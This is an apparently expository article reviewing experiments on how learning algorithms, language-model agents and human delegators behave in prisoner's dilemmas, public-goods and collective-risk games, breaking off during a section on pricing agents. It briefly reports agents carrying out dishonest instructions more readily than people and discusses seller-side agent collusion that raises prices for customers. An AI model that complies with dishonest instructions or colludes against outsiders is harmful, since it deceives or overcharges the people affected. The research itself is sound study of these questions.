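Cooperation between a system's users can hurt everyone else. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), 129 people played firms in groups of three, each choosing how much to produce. Some received advice secretly biased towards producing less. They kept output below the equilibrium level and earned more than they would have at equilibrium.

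At equilibrium in this game, each firm produces 24.75 units and earns about 613. If all three cut output to 16.5, each earns about 817. The experiment had no real buyers, but the demand curve implies that buyers' gain would fall from about 2,757 to 1,225. Total welfare, for firms and buyers together, would fall by a fifth, from about 4,594 to 3,675.

In the simple case, suppose each act of cooperation also harms outsiders by h. A system that serves no outsiders still cooperates when pb > c, however large h is. If it also serves a share p of the outsiders, it cooperates only when p(b − h) > c. For example, if b is 3, c is 1 and h is 2.5, each act of cooperation lowers total welfare by 0.5. A system that serves 90% of sellers and no customers would still have the sellers cooperate, because 0.9 × 3 is 2.7, which is more than 1. If it also served 90% of customers, it would not, because 0.9 ×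 0.5 is 0.45, which is less than 1.

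## How AI agents play the dilemma compared with people

Theory predicts that loyal agents will defect in a single round of the standard dilemma, but it doesn't predict what they will do in repeated play. Researchers have measured the behavior of both learning algorithms, which start with no information about the game and adjust to the payoffs they receive, and language models, which are given the rules in a prompt.

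### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, simple learning agents that economists often use to study automated pricing. In its version of the dilemma, each player gets R if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12. The twelve settings combine three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with four values of the discount factor δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95).

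A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each move it could make after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each number estimates the total discounted payoff from making that move and playing as well as possible afterwards. After every round, the algorithm updates the number for the move it just made:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (payoff + δ × best value for the next move)

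Suppose δ is 0.9, R is 40, and the algorithm assigns a value of 300 to cooperating after mutual cooperation. If both players cooperate again and cooperation is still its best option, the new value is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.9 × 300), or 301.5. The algorithm normally makes the move with the higher value, but it sometimes moves at random to test the alternatives. At first all its moves are random, and the chance of a random move halves about every 30,000 rounds.

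Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms in each setting. Each pair trained together until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until the pair had played a billion. The researchers then stopped the learning and recorded another 1,000 rounds. For people, they combined earlier laboratory data with new experiments on 240 participants, who played a series of repeated games for money and changed partners between games. In these games, δ was the probability that a game would continue for another round.

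The table shows how often each group cooperated, with the algorithms first and people second:

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| **δ = 0.75** | 0%, 19% | 0.4%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| **δ = 0.95** | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People cooperated more than AI agents in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Both groups generally cooperated more when the reward was higher or the future mattered more.

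These rates translate almost directly into welfare. Let c be the share of moves that are cooperative and x the share of rounds in which the two players choose differently. The average payoff per player is then

25 + c(R − 25) − x((R + 25)/2 − 31).

Since x can't exceed 2c or 2(1 − c), the payoff must fall within a fairly narrow range even if x is unknown. When R is 40 and δ is 0.75, people average between 32.7 and 33.9 points a round, and the algorithms average just over 25. The best possible average for the two players alone is 40, so people lose 6 to 7 points each, and the algorithms lose nearly all of the 15 points that cooperation could add. When R is 48 and δ is 0.95, people lose 3 to 4 points each. The algorithms lose about 10, assuming their moves differ in a tenth of rounds, the average across runs with the main learning settings.

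### Why the algorithms avoid risky cooperation

The gap is widest where cooperation could pay but the other player might not go along with it. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each player chooses between grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects, and always defecting. With R at 40, the total discounted payoffs are:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
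| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

Grim trigger gains 35 if the other player also uses it and loses 13 if the other player always defects, so it is worth trying if the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 13/48, or 27%. With R at 32, the gain shrinks to 3 and the required chance rises to 81%. People's cooperation rate was 60% in the first case and 19% in the second, so they seem to have responded to this risk. The algorithms almost never cooperated in either case. They began to cooperate more often at δ = 0.9, where a 9% chance of meeting a cooperator is enough if R is 40.

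Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more than the algorithms because they have a lifetime of practice and can work out what the other player intends, while the algorithms start with no experience. The payoffs also encourage a beginner to defect. When R, the payoff to each player for mutual cooperation, is 40, cooperating with a partner who moves at random earns an average of 26, and defecting earns 37.5. Once both algorithms have learned to defect, cooperating earns more only if they happen to return to it at about the same time.

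Algorithms often learn odd strategies. Among people, tit for tat, grim trigger and close variants made up 83% to 95% of estimated strategies when R was at least 40 and δ at least 0.9. With R at 48 and δ at 0.95, 64% of algorithms instead learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round, a strategy Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. Two such algorithms alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they average 36.5 points instead of 48. The strategy isn't a best reply to itself, because a player who always defected against it would average 37.5. As δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the strategy became more common and the algorithms' cooperation rate fell from 66% to 60%.

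Another common strategy among the algorithms, win-stay-lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move. When two algorithms both use it, they can recover from an accidental defection by both defecting in the next round and then cooperating again. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection would end cooperation permanently.

How much the algorithms cooperate depends on how they learn. With 50 times as much random exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 (85% against 83% when R was 40, and 91% against 88% when R was 48). But at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, the extra exploration cut their cooperation from 39% to about 20%. A principal who buys such an algorithm may not know how much exploration its developer chose.

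In the main comparison, people changed partners between games, but each algorithm kept the same partner throughout. The algorithms cooperated much less when Kasberger and colleagues reshuffled them in groups of ten so that they changed partners too. Cooperation then stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger.

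These results apply to agents that store values in small tables and play a game with two moves. They also leave out what happened during training, when a principal using a live system would already be gaining or losing money.

### Language models in one round and in many

Language models don't need millions of rounds to learn a game, but they may not respond to its incentives. Kasberger and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 in an earlier, 2023 version of their paper, and its cooperation rate didn't change with either R or δ.

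More recent models usually defect when there is only one round. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, and all but GPT-4o, the oldest, usually defected. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. They also found that when the prompt mentioned similarity, the models' written reasoning nearly always appealed to the model's own payoff and rarely to the total payoff. Yet a small change to the prompt could alter the choice. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

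In other experiments, language models cooperated more than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. A model from the Qwen family cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. People cooperated much less when they could no longer build a relationship with a partner, but most of the models did not. The models' high cooperation rates therefore don't show that they would protect a principal from a partner who defects.

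How the prompt describes the goal and the horizon can decide the outcome. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, two buyers each value a unit at 15 and pay a price per unit equal to the total quantity they buy. In equilibrium, each buys 5 units and gains 25. If each bought only 3.75, each would gain 28.1.

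Agents prompted to maximise only their payoff for the current round made the best reply and ended up at the equilibrium. When the goal covered several rounds, they changed their quantities slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When the prompt also made clear that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, they tended to cooperate. In one run, both agents started at 5 units. The first cut its purchases to 4 and then to 3.75, the second followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. This removed the whole welfare loss of 6.25, counting only the buyers' welfare.

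In the other game, the prompt nearly gave the agents the answer. Two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total to either of them, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and gain 0.5. The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and it told the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents did so and came close to the best joint result. If both bid 0.1, for example, each gains 0.9. This shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would have chosen one by itself. Lower bids also only shift money from the seller to the agents, so total welfare including the seller stays at 2.

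The agents retaliated when cooperation broke down. In the quantity game, Yao and colleagues forced one agent to raise its purchases to 5.625, and the other raised its own from 3.75 to 5. When the first agent then cut back to 2.5, the second returned to 3.75. Cooperation also faded towards the end, when one agent raised its purchases in round 9 of 10 and played its best reply in the last round, as theory predicts for a game with a known end. With more than two agents, cooperation depended on each agent seeing what each of the others had done. When the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was enough to calculate the price.

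Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, also found a shift towards defection near the end of ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Their prompts called the moves Option A and Option B so that the models couldn't just pick the one that sounded nicer. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses similarly neutral labels, with players investing in a green or a blue project. Even with neutral labels, the models in the ten-round games behaved differently in English and Vietnamese, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

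### Reasoning, punishment and training

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length before answering often free-rode, although they might be expected to find the gains from cooperation more easily. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Contributing therefore left an agent with fewer tokens but the group with more.

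In each round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. Agents had another 20 tokens for this stage, so each would earn 40 a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. The prompt included the rules and the history but no goal.

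| | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The last three are reasoning models. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as the model that contributed the most.

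Contributions are a poor measure of welfare in this game. High-effort o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned less, and even less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so o3-mini's average contribution of 12.6 should have raised its average payoff to about 47.5. The actual payoff was about 10.5 tokens lower. Rewards only transfer tokens, but each token spent on punishment reduces the total by four, so the shortfall implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens a round on punishing others. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but achieved about two thirds of the possible gain of 12 tokens.

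More reasoning didn't always increase free riding. With o3-mini, the share of free riders was 7% at low reasoning effort, zero at medium and 30% at high. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It is also debatable whether free riding is a failure, since a principal who wanted the highest payoff in a single round would want the agent to free ride.

Training may matter as well as reasoning. *Coopshift* (2026) tests language models at different training checkpoints on the same 84 sets of payoffs across seven games, played either once or repeatedly with shorter and longer histories. It reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, amplifies a "memory curse" on cooperation. If so, two models that started out alike could play differently after further training, though perhaps only once they had a history of play.

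### Does cooperation survive an instruction to maximise?

Many experiments describe a game without telling the model whose payoff to care about, but someone who sends an agent to bargain will usually make that clear. These experiments therefore don't show whether a model that cooperates by default will still cooperate for a principal who wants the highest payoff.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six agents each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is below one half, the group does best if nobody contributes. When p is above one half, it does best if the pool reaches exactly 120, for example if each agent contributes 20.

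This game differs from a standard prisoner's dilemma. At high risk, an agent does better by contributing if its contribution completes the pool, but by keeping its money if nobody else contributes. At zero risk, contributing hurts the contributor and helps nobody, so it can't be a sign of concern for others or of caution.

Huynh and colleagues tested one cheap production model from each of five providers, the kind a company might use to run many agents. Six copies of the same model played together, and the original prompt stated no goal. Averaged over risk levels from 0 to 100%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost 21% of the best attainable payoff, GPT-5.6 Luna 25%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26%, Qwen3-235B 57% and Grok 4.20 80%. Gemini, GPT and Claude lost mostly by contributing when the risk was too small to justify it. Grok kept contributing after the pool had reached its target. Qwen's agents typically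 contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so they missed a target they would have reached by contributing 2 units again.

In the original version of this experiment, published in 2008, people responded more to the risk than the AI models did. Groups of people reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Three of the five models almost always reached it whatever the risk, which looks more cooperative but is wasteful when the risk is low.

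The researchers then replaced phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones. This made little difference at zero risk. In a further version, they kept the neutral wording and added an opening that said that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average number of units that each agent contributed:

| | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
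|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

At zero risk, the models' contributions without a goal poorly predicted their contributions with one. Claude and Gemini went from contributing about half of their money to almost nothing when given a goal, while Grok's contributions barely changed.

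But the instruction didn't make the models good at maximising their payoffs. At 10% risk, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each, which left them with 20 when they could have expected 36 if nobody had contributed. A very risk-averse player might accept the lower payoff, but the prompt contained no instruction to be cautious. Qwen's groups never reached the target under this instruction. At 90% risk, its agents had an expected payoff of about 3, although 20 was available. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

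In separate questions during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which of two plans had the higher expected payoff. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. The models also played alongside five scripted partners. In some of these games, nothing the model did could affect whether the pool reached its target. The model's total contribution was exactly the best one in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best total was the fair share that most of the models tended to contribute anyway.

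Qwen and Grok, which lost the most, were both versions without a reasoning mode. This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning harms cooperation, although with only one model per provider there could be many other explanations. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal and no goal that favoured the group, so part of the change may have come from stating any goal at all.

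The experiments suggest that a principal's instructions matter more than a model's default once the default clearly lowers the payoff. Gemini Pro played the equilibrium when told to maximise the current round's payoff and could cooperate when told to look further ahead. Personas, such as the neutral and rival characters in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, have a similar influence. In a one-off dilemma, the safest prediction is that an agent told to maximise its principal's payoff will defect. In a long game, the prediction depends on the horizon in the prompt, what the agent can see of the others' moves, and which agents it meets.

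Tests in which a model plays only copies of itself don't show how it plays in a mixed group. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen agent in a group with five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share and the Qwen agent usually skipped the last payment. All-Gemini groups had never missed the target. Groups of Claude agents did better with a Qwen agent among them because the Claude agents tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to.

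## What people decide when they can delegate

Before AI agents play each other, the people they represent decide whether to delegate and what to ask for. Being able to delegate may change how people treat each other. Someone who would cooperate in person might program an agent to defect, and someone who would cooperate with a person might take advantage of that person's agent. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments where people play for money. Most measure how often people cooperate, and only a few measure what people earn.

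### Four games, with and without an agent

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are studying how delegation changes behaviour in four well-known games. They plan to recruit 3,200 participants, according to RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Terrucha works, and they preregistered the experiments by recording their plans in advance. Some participants play for themselves, some must delegate, and some choose between the two. Participants who delegate control what the agent does by writing its rules, setting its goal, picking its training data or writing its prompt, depending on the type of agent.

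One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma. The others have different incentives:

- In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.
- In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to do the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.
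- In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say.

In the first results, delegation reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, but led to more prosocial choices in the dictator game. A gift in the standard dictator game doesn't change the two players' combined payoff, while cooperation in the other three games usually increases it. Delegation therefore seems to have made people more generous only where generosity doesn't increase the combined payoff.

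Participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing the game on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, this could make matters worse, because people who earned more when their agents defected would learn to keep delegating.

RC Trust reports the direction of these effects, but not their size or how delegation changed the players' combined earnings.

### Programming an agent to avoid a shared loss

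Earlier experiments were more favourable to delegation. They used the collective-risk dilemma, the shared-pool game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to groups of AI agents. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played the ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had 40 units, and the group faced a 90% risk of catastrophe if it missed its target of 120.

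| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people picked from a set of five | 13 of 15 |
| Agents that people configured themselves | 7 of 8 |
| People and agents together | 11 of 16 |

At this level of risk, each player keeps 20 units if everyone contributes a fair share and the group reaches the target, but can expect to keep only 4 if nobody contributes. The experiment had few groups, so even if delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of delegation about one time in six.

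Earnings also varied more when agents played, because some agents contributed much more than others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that most participants said afterwards they would prefer to play the game themselves.

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk only 50%. Some participants chose their contributions round by round. Others filled in a table of rules for an agent and couldn't change the rules during the game. The table specified what to contribute in the first round and how to respond to the other players' average contribution. It also set a pool size at which the agent would switch to another set of responses.

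When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 per round, delegating groups contributed significantly more than groups without agents, with an average pool of about 92, but were no more likely to reach the target. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, delegation did not significantly change contributions, but only about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of groups that played for themselves. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target in the first game, while 37 of 44 groups without agents did.

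These results are about contributions and success, and neither is the same as welfare. The four players start with 160 units between them, so one can work out what they can expect to keep for a given pool:

| Final pool | Expected total kept by the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 78 | 41 |
| 80 | 80 |
| 92 | 68 |

With a 50% risk, contributing nothing is as good for the group on average as hitting the target exactly. The worst result is a near miss, because players contribute almost the full amount and still face the risk. A group that misses by 2 units loses 39 in expected welfare, while one that overshoots by 12 loses only 12. Delegation therefore reduced welfare mainly by making groups less precise in hitting the target. People who played for themselves often contributed heavily at first and then less as the pool filled up, but few agents did this.

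The participants then played a surprise second game with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions. With three possible contributions, the average pool came down to 79.85, almost exactly the target, but individual groups still finished well above or below it. Groups that had failed without agents tended to contribute less in the second game, although there were only seven of them.

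Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may feel less betrayed by low contributors. Another possible reason is that delegators could see between games how the others had programmed their agents, so they could tell a badly designed rule from a selfish one. People who played for themselves had no such evidence about one another's intentions.

### Commitment and responsibility

The usual explanation for why delegation helps is that an agent commits its principal to a rule in advance. This prevents both opportunistic defection and angry retaliation against low contributors.

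Committing to a decision in advance may matter more than delegating it to an AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. So did people who stated in advance what they would do in each situation. If the commitment explains the effect, written instructions that can't be changed later might work as well as an agent.

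This kind of commitment can't help much in a single round of the standard dilemma, because the players have no later chance to break a promise. It also doesn't change the other side's incentives if they can't see the rule.

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary model to study another advantage of delegation, which is that it changes when mistakes can happen. Whether or not they delegate, simulated players have the same five strategies, such as always contributing 2 or making up for others' low contributions. They play the six-person game with a 90% risk, and successful strategies spread through a population of 100. Players without agents can make a mistake in any round, while those with agents can make one only before the game, by entering a wrong setting or picking the wrong ready-made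 agent. The agent then follows its rule perfectly.

Every kind of mistake makes groups less successful. But players who program an agent still do better than those who play for themselves when the error rate is below about 16%, and players who pick a ready-made agent do better up to about 45%. Delegation increases contributions only up to error rates of about 10% for programmed agents and 18% for ready-made ones.

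The number of choices people make helps to explain these results, because at the same error rate, more choices make a mistake more likely. With a rate of 10%, someone who makes ten choices has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. Someone who programs the model's simple agent enters four settings, for a 34% chance, and someone who picks a ready-made agent makes one choice, for a 10% chance. The agents in the experiment with 460 people had 8 or 12 settings in their rules and switch point, which would raise the chance of a mistake to 57% or 72%. The model also leaves out the main advantage people had in that experiment, the ability to change their plan as the pool grew.

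Delegation can also make people more selfish by letting them shift the blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review experiments in which principals picked the human delegates who would give away the least money, so recipients got less than when principals decided for themselves. In another experiment, people who could punish unfair outcomes directed some of their punishment at the delegate instead of the principal.

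People may find it harder to use an AI agent as cover for selfishness if they have to write down the selfish rule. That could be why people in Terrucha and Köbis's experiments were more generous in the dictator game when they delegated. Vague instructions may have the opposite effect. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct agents to do a task in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when the interface let them ask implicitly. Agents were also often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

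Neither mechanism fully explains why delegation reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Writing a rule may encourage people to think about strategy. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies in which people designed negotiating or trading agents that behaved more like the selfish players of game theory than people usually do.

### Too little delegation

*Choose Your Agent*, the bargaining study that describes delegation as a social dilemma of adoption, measures welfare directly. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Social welfare is the three players' combined gain as a share of the maximum possible. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI reached 53.7% of that maximum.

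Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plans, and a delegate acted without asking for approval. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

| | Change in group gain, compared with no AI | Participants who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisor** | +0.6 points | 44% |
| **Coach** | +2.6 points | 15% |
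| **Delegate** | +8.4 points | 19% |

Access to a delegate would cut the welfare loss from about 46% to 38% of the best attainable total, yet fewer than one in five participants preferred the delegate. Another 21% wanted no AI. Many of those who preferred the advisor said they liked to stay in control.

The 8.4-point increase is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign groups to play with or without AI.

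In games with delegates, players who made all their own proposals each gained 21.8% of the best group total, and players who used the delegate gained 20.1%. Players in games without AI gained 17.9%. If delegation caused these differences, adoption would be a free-rider problem even if no one were uncomfortable about losing control. Everyone would benefit from having delegates in the game, but each player would do best by letting others delegate.

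The experiment can't show whether adoption is a prisoner's dilemma, because players decided for themselves whether to delegate. Good bargainers may have been less likely to do so. The paper's estimate that delegating is worth 4.3 points to the person who does it also includes the benefit of other players' delegates. A test would have to measure what a player gains by delegating while the others' choices stay the same. That would require assigning delegates at random to individual players instead of whole groups.

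It is also unclear why the delegate did better than the advisor. According to the paper, people spoiled the advisor's good suggestions. They changed 29% of its proposals, more often making trades smaller than larger. But accepted offers made with the advisor's help were about as common as the delegate's and created almost as much value (3.20 per trade against 3.29). The larger difference was in offers that people made without any help, which created 3.11 per trade in games with delegates and 2.68 in games with advisors. The delegates may have encouraged people to make bolder offers, but the advisors' equally good offers had no such effect.

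### Facing someone else's AI

Delegation also affects the people on the other side, who may treat an agent differently from the person it represents. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,905 participants. ChatGPT sometimes chose for one player, who received the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the other got 1.

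People cooperated 56% of the time with a human and 49% of the time with ChatGPT. They also trusted the AI less and made it lower offers in other games. Dvorak and colleagues concluded that using AI lowered welfare, reducing expected payoffs by 6% across five games and by 3% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The 3% figure matches what would happen if two people who each cooperated 49% of the time played each other. It leaves out the choices ChatGPT made. In the published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), the researchers included those choices and found that AI raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because ChatGPT always cooperated. The cooperation rates imply roughly these payoffs:

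| | Player with access to ChatGPT | Other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose for themselves** | 4.37 | 4.37 | 8.73 |
| **ChatGPT chooses for one player** | 2.96 | 6.53 | 9.49 |
| **The same, if people treated ChatGPT like a human** | 3.24 | 6.32 | 9.56 |

The two players can earn at most 10 in total, and ChatGPT cut their shortfall from that maximum from 1.27 to 0.51. People's worse treatment of the AI reduced the total by only 0.07. But the principal earned 1.41 less than when playing in person, while the other player earned 2.16 more. A principal who knew this would have no selfish reason to delegate, since defecting against someone who cooperates 56% of the time earns an average of 5.80.

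Participants delegated 38% of their decisions when the other side would know about the AI and 41% when it wouldn't. They got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn how ChatGPT played. People who didn't know whether they faced an AI behaved much as they did towards humans. Hiding the AI therefore prevented the adverse reaction, but in this game that reaction was a small part of the effect on welfare. The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and an agent instructed to maximise its principal's payoff would probably cooperate less readily.

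### When people exploit an agent

Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the machine penalty. It could affect ordinary business, since AI agents already negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart (*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 2026). *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people trusted AI agents but were less willing to cooperate with them than with humans, so mistrust isn't the only cause. In a 2025 study, Deroy and colleagues found the same reluctance in the United States but not in Japan, where people felt much the same about exploiting an agent as about exploiting a person.

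Many of these experiments may exaggerate the penalty for agents that act on someone's behalf. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) compared different ways of handling a machine's winnings in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were considerably kinder to the machine when they knew a human would receive its payoff. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human.

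People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how the agent behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with selfish, cooperative or fair agents after exchanging messages. Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did, even though they occasionally broke their promises. An agent that always gives in may be easy to exploit, so a principal who wants people to cooperate might do better with a fair one. The reported result is about cooperation, however, and doesn't show which agent would have earned its principal the most.

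### One conversation before play

A short conversation may remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

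Players could sustain cooperation even without a conversation by using grim trigger, as long as the chance that the game continues is at least 35%. But they still need some reason to expect cooperation, because grim trigger is worth trying only if the chance that the other player also uses it is above 27%.

| | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated | Average payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|
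| **GPT-5.2, no chat** | 49% | 45% | 22.9–23.7 |
| **GPT-5.2, one chat before the game** | 84% | 81% | 27.6–27.8 |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before every round** | 85% | 83% | 27.8–28.1 |
| **Human, chat before every round** | about 77% | 69% | 26.0–26.4 |

Anwar and Georgalos report cooperation but not welfare, though the payoffs limit average welfare to the ranges in the last column. If a principal received GPT-5.2's points, one chat would remove about two thirds of the combined welfare loss to the participant and that principal. Further chats added very little. GPT-5.2 nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little left to negotiate.

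Some of the improvement could have causes other than chat. The participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were at a laboratory in Lancaster, while those who played it without chatting were in Birmingham, as were the pairs of humans. Anwar and Georgalos expect the location to make no difference, because both laboratories recruit similar students. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 faced a machine penalty when participants couldn't chat with it.

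Participants also seemed to use different strategies against humans and GPT-5.2. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, at an estimated 40%. The most common strategy against GPT-5.2 was unconditional cooperation, also at an estimated 40%, compared with 15% against a human.

If people cooperate unconditionally with a friendly agent, its principal could exploit them by having it chat politely and then defect, earning 37 points a round instead of 30. But GPT-5.2 seldom defected, and until an agent defects, people who would always cooperate behave the same as people who would retaliate. The experiment therefore can't show how long people would have kept cooperating with an agent that broke its word.

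## Pricing agents whose cooperation costs customers

When sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers bear the cost. Pricing agents that serve their sellers loyally can face a prisoner's dilemma, but customers are better off if the agents don't cooperate.

### What sellers gain and customers lose

Economists often test pricing agents in a market with two similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. Each of 100 potential customers buys one of the products or nothing. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

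q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and others altogether. In a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.473. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. The demand formula also gives the customers' gain, which economists call consumer surplus:

| | Firms' profits | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
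| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3, 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| One charges 1.473, the other 1.925 | 36.8, 11.8 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7, 33.7 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

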